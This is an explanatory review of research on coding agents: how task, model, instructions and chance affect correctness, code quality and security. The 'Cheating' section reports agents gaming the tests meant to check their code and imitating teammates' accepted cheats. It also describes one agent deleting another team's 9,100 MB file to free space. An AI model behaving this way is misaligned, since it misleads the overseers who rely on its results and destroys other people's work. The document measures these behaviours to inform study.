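Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, gives a small example of one flaw leading to another. He maintains CCMenu, a Mac application that displays the status of automated builds, and asked an agent to add support for the code-hosting service GitLab by following three existing files for GitHub. In those files, the access token is optional wherever a request can work without one. The agent's GitLab functions all required a token, but the code compiled, so nothing looked wrong.

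The next task needed to call those functions without a token, and the compiler rejected the call. Doernenburg pasted the error back to the agent, which changed the call to pass an empty string. That worked, but the program could now represent a missing token in two ways, and every later call without a token would need the same workaround. The correct fix was to add one question mark to each function's declaration. The existing code had this right, so the model introduced the mistake, and the agent then built on it. Doernenburg also had to stop agents from adding a cache that the program didn't need, and found that they had repeated the logic for building web addresses in several places. He calls the account "just" an anecdote, and he got better code from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 than from the older tool that made the token mistake.

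CodeScene's *From 0 to 80% agent-assisted commits, and increased code quality* reports that Code Health fell at loveholidays, a British travel agency, even though engineers had written quality rules into their agents' instruction files. The engineers then added a check that rejects any commit scoring below 10 out of 10 and sends the agent back to improve the code. The score recovered within days, and agents now contribute to 80% of the company's commits.

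CodeScene sells the check, and its account has no comparison group. Its customer loveholidays isn't an independent source either, since the programme of TechDebt (2026), a conference on technical debt, lists a joint talk by CodeScene's Markus Borg and loveholidays' Stuart Caborn. A more basic problem is that the check enforces the same score that CodeScene uses to show the recovery, and code can satisfy an analyser without getting better by other measures, as Kadam found with the repair loop. The share of releases that caused failures at loveholidays stayed near 1% to 2% as agent use grew. That is better evidence that the code still worked, but it is little help in judging whether the check made a difference.

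The failure of written rules at loveholidays matches the result in *SlopCodeBench*, where guidance lowered the level of erosion but left its growth almost unchanged. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test an enforced check, so we still don't know whether one would slow the growth in a controlled run.

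## How much the model and the task explain

Most of the experiments so far changed the instructions or the code and kept the model and the task fixed. Testing whether the model and the task matter most requires comparing many tasks or many models under the same conditions, which Gilboy did on a small scale. Gemini CLI was roughly 25% to 30% less likely to solve his nine tasks than Claude Code or Codex. The agents solved some tasks every time but others less than half the time. A very complex function in the starting code lowered success about as much as switching to the worst agent, but too few attempts included one for it to explain much of the overall variation.

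### Predicting success from the task

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) measured how much the task explains an agent's success, using 45,769 repair tasks from 1,553 mostly Python projects. One agent, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness, had attempted each task 4.8 times on average. It solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 32.5% on none and 17.7% on only some. An attempt succeeded if it passed the project's tests, so the study measured correctness.

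Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much depends on the task. If each attempt is scored 1 or 0, the average pass rate of 0.593 gives a variance across all attempts of 0.593 × 0.407 = 0.241. The pass rates of the tasks have a standard deviation of 0.455, so the variance between tasks is 0.455² = 0.207. For this agent, then, the task accounts for about 86% of the variance in success (0.207 / 0.241), or about 82% after correcting for the small number of attempts per task. That share includes any effect of the request, since each task had only one.

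To separate the two, Al-Haque and Johnson described every task with 54 numbers that a program can compute without running the agent. Thirteen describe the developers' own fix, such as how many lines it deletes. Fourteen describe the project, such as how many files it has and how deeply its folders are nested. The other 27 describe the language of the request, such as its length and the number of pronouns per sentence. They trained a statistical model on 36,615 of the tasks and used it to predict the agent's results on the remaining 9,154.

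| Features used | AUC | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.599 | 2.5 |
| Project | 0.839 | 35.0 |
| Developers' fix | 0.846 | 37.5 |
| Fix and project | 0.861 | 40.1 |
| All three | 0.863 | 40.6 |

The AUC measures how well the statistical model separates tasks the agent solved at least once from tasks it never solved, with 0.5 being no better than chance. R² measures how much of the variation in pass rates the model explains. Guessing the average pass rate for every task would give a typical error of 45.5 percentage points. Using all the features reduces the typical error to 35.0 points, which gives an R² of about 41% (1 − 35.0²/45.5²). Using the request's features alone would reduce it only to 44.9 points.

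The best predictors of failure were how many lines the fix deletes, how many separate places it edits and how far apart those places are. The task with the highest predicted chance of success, 99.7%, needed a compact edit in two places in Pygments, a program that colours source code. The task with the lowest, 1.3%, needed a moderate-sized fix in Nikola, a website generator whose project has many top-level folders.

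The project's 35.0% may overstate the effect of size and layout. Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task rather than by project, and each project supplied an average of about 29 tasks. Most of the test tasks therefore came from projects that were also in the training data. An exact file count and size in bytes are nearly enough to identify a project, so the statistical model could predict failure by identifying projects where the agent usually fails, even if size and layout were not the reason.

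### Why a weak prompt feature is not a weak prompt

The features in the table measure how a request is built, not whether it contains what the agent needs, so they can't show that requests don't matter. For example, the company in the `refund_total` request keeps 5 euros of every refund. Stating the fee adds a few words and perhaps a pronoun, which barely changes the features, but without that information no agent can write the correct function. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge a related limit. A sentence can be grammatically ambiguous while its context makes the meaning obvious, and a simple sentence can mislead.

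The requests also came from benchmarks, whose tasks must be described well enough for tests to grade the resulting code. The requests therefore probably vary less than what users type, which limits how much of the variance they can explain. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed information from such descriptions, an agent's success fell by nearly half.

Similarly, the project features count files and folders but don't measure duplicated logic, long functions or misleading names, so the study doesn't test Tornhill's view that poor code causes failures.

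More than half of the differences between tasks remain unexplained. Al-Haque and Johnson attribute part of this to chance, since the agent's results on the same task vary. But by the calculation above, chance accounts for only about 5% of the variance in pass rates. The rest must come from things the features don't capture, which could include missing facts, unfair tests, or libraries the model doesn't know.

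Wording did matter more to the predictions for tasks of medium difficulty. Al-Haque and Johnson used Shapley values again, this time to divide each prediction among the features behind it. At least one feature of the request was among the five largest contributors for 70.3% of the tasks near the average prediction, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tasks and 6.8% of the hardest. This makes sense, because clearer wording makes little difference when a task is trivial or beyond the agent's ability.

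The pattern is partly arithmetic, however. On tasks near the average, the contributions from features of the fix and the project are small or cancel out, so a modest contribution from the wording ranks higher. In one such task, from the database tool sqlglot, a high number of prepositional phrases per clause was the second-largest contributor, lowering the predicted chance of success from about 73% to 68.5%.

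### Different models on identical tasks

Al-Haque and Johnson tested one agent, so their data can't show how the choice of model affects the results. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, ran 18 models in the same harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI, on SWE-bench Verified and on the longer tasks of DeepSWE. The table shows five of them.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified solved (%) | DeepSWE solved (%) |
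|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.4 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0 | 21.2 |

People who blame the model predicted that models would still differ widely when the request and the code are identical, and on DeepSWE they do. The size of the difference depends on the task, so there is no single figure for how much the model matters. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 are less than one point apart on SWE-bench Verified, a set of short repairs, and 26.5 points apart on DeepSWE, a set of long projects.

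Rankings also change with the kind of work. On an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, so the results are only indirect evidence about code, but they show that a top benchmark score doesn't guarantee work an employer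 would accept.

### Edits the task didn't need

Two agents can both solve a task and still leave a project in different states. Goel and colleagues measured one difference that bears on maintainability, unneeded code in patches. They took patches that had passed the hidden tests, removed one block of changed code at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, the block counted as unneeded. Suppose an agent fixes the O'Brien bug in `order_total` and also makes the function strip spaces from customers' names. Removing the stripping breaks no test, so that block counts as unneeded even though it changes what the function does.

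Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34 unneeded blocks of code per solved task on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23. Across all 18 models, the average share of code blocks that the tests needed ranged from 76.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The three Gemini Flash models still left more unneeded code than the developers when Goel and colleagues compared only the 99 tasks that every model had solved, so the differences weren't due to some models solving harder tasks. Moving the same model from Copilot CLI to Claude Code or another harness on SWE-bench Verified changed the share by at most 1.6 points, while the models differed by up to 18 points.

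Stronger models still leave unneeded code. In Kadam's comparison of thirteen models, those that solved more problems had fewer SonarQube issues. But on SWE-bench Verified, solving more tasks was not associated with leaving less unneeded code, and on DeepSWE the models that solved more tasks left more of it (a rank correlation of −0.59 between tasks solved and the share of needed code). A team that picks a model by its pass rate may therefore get larger changes to review. Reviewers can't skip the extra code, because 89% of the unneeded blocks probed changed the program's behaviour.

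Agents added 83% of the 3,987 unneeded blocks in steps where they were writing the fix. Only 154 came from steps where they were exploring or reproducing the bug, so a harness that deletes leftover debugging code would remove very little of the excess. Goel and colleagues also asked models to justify every part of their own patches and drop what they couldn't defend. The models found 35.5% of the unneeded code, and the deletions broke 1.8% of the patches. The researchers did not test asking models for small changes. They cite one study in which such requests barely helped in whole repositories, and others in which instructions to preserve existing code reduced over-editing in single functions.

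How agents compare with developers depends a lot on the test for "unneeded" code. Judged by the hidden tests alone, 33% of the developers' code blocks would count as unneeded, because those tests don't cover everything a developer cares about. By that measure, the share of necessary code was 2.3 points higher for agents than for developers. When the researchers also checked the program's behaviour, it was 4.5 points lower for agents. The differences between models are more reliable, since the ranking hardly changed when the researchers weighted blocks by length or left out patches with a single block.

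### Cheating

Models differ most in whether their agents do the task honestly. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared folder deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

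The scenarios cover more than programming, and the estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. But no plausible error would close a gap of 62 points. Cheating directly affects correctness when an agent games the tests meant to check its code. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% of SWE-bench Verified in the comparison by Goel and colleagues, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 5, so a high pass rate doesn't imply a low cheating rate.

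But how often a model cheats can also change with its instructions and with what it sees other agents do. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 almost stopped gaming the tests on one set of tasks when given a stricter request. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated on their own did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

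A teammate's accepted cheat is existing work in the agent's context, much like the flawed functions that agents copied in the experiments on surrounding code. That context can therefore change an agent's cheating rate as much as the choice of model does. A team can use a ranking like Gray Swan's to choose a starting model, but not to predict how that model will behave in a project where earlier agents have already cheated.

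### The same run three times

Users cannot control some of the variation. The replay experiment in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* tested each of 70 flaws three times in each of eight setups. In 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and setup (22.0%), the flaw returned in some of the three identical runs but not in others.

The 22.0% can be turned into a share of variance. If a flaw returns with probability p in each run, the chance that three runs disagree is

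```
1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)
```

A 22.0% rate of disagreement therefore means that p(1 − p), the variance between identical runs, averages 0.073. Flaws returned in 25.8% of all 1,680 runs, so the total variance is 0.258 × 0.742 = 0.192. The variance between the average rates of the eight setups is 0.0126. Dividing each part by the total gives approximate shares:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
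|---|---|
| The flaw, and how it responded to each setup | 55% |
| Chance between identical runs | 38% |
| The setup's average effect | 7% |

The setup explains a small share of the variation in how often flaws returned, even though they returned about four times as often with detailed technical instructions as with "ready for production" in the request. Most flaws returned either rarely or often regardless of the setup, and 35 of the 70 returned at least once in three or more setups.

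The eight setups also allow a comparison between the model and things the user controls. Replacing the weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the middle one, GPT-5.6 Terra, lowered the rate from 39.5% to 25.7%, a drop of 13.8 points. Adding the security-hardening guide to Terra's harness lowered the rate by the same amount. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than Terra, at 26.2%. All three models are from one family, so a wider choice could show larger differences.

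Chance accounts for a smaller share of the variance between attempts in Al-Haque and Johnson's results, roughly 18%. The two figures come from different agents and tasks, so they don't show that security is generally less predictable than correctness. Both are large enough to mislead a developer who tries each wording of a request only once. If a flaw appears in half of an agent's attempts, a developer who sees it, rewrites the request and tries again will see it disappear half the time, even if the new wording has no effect.
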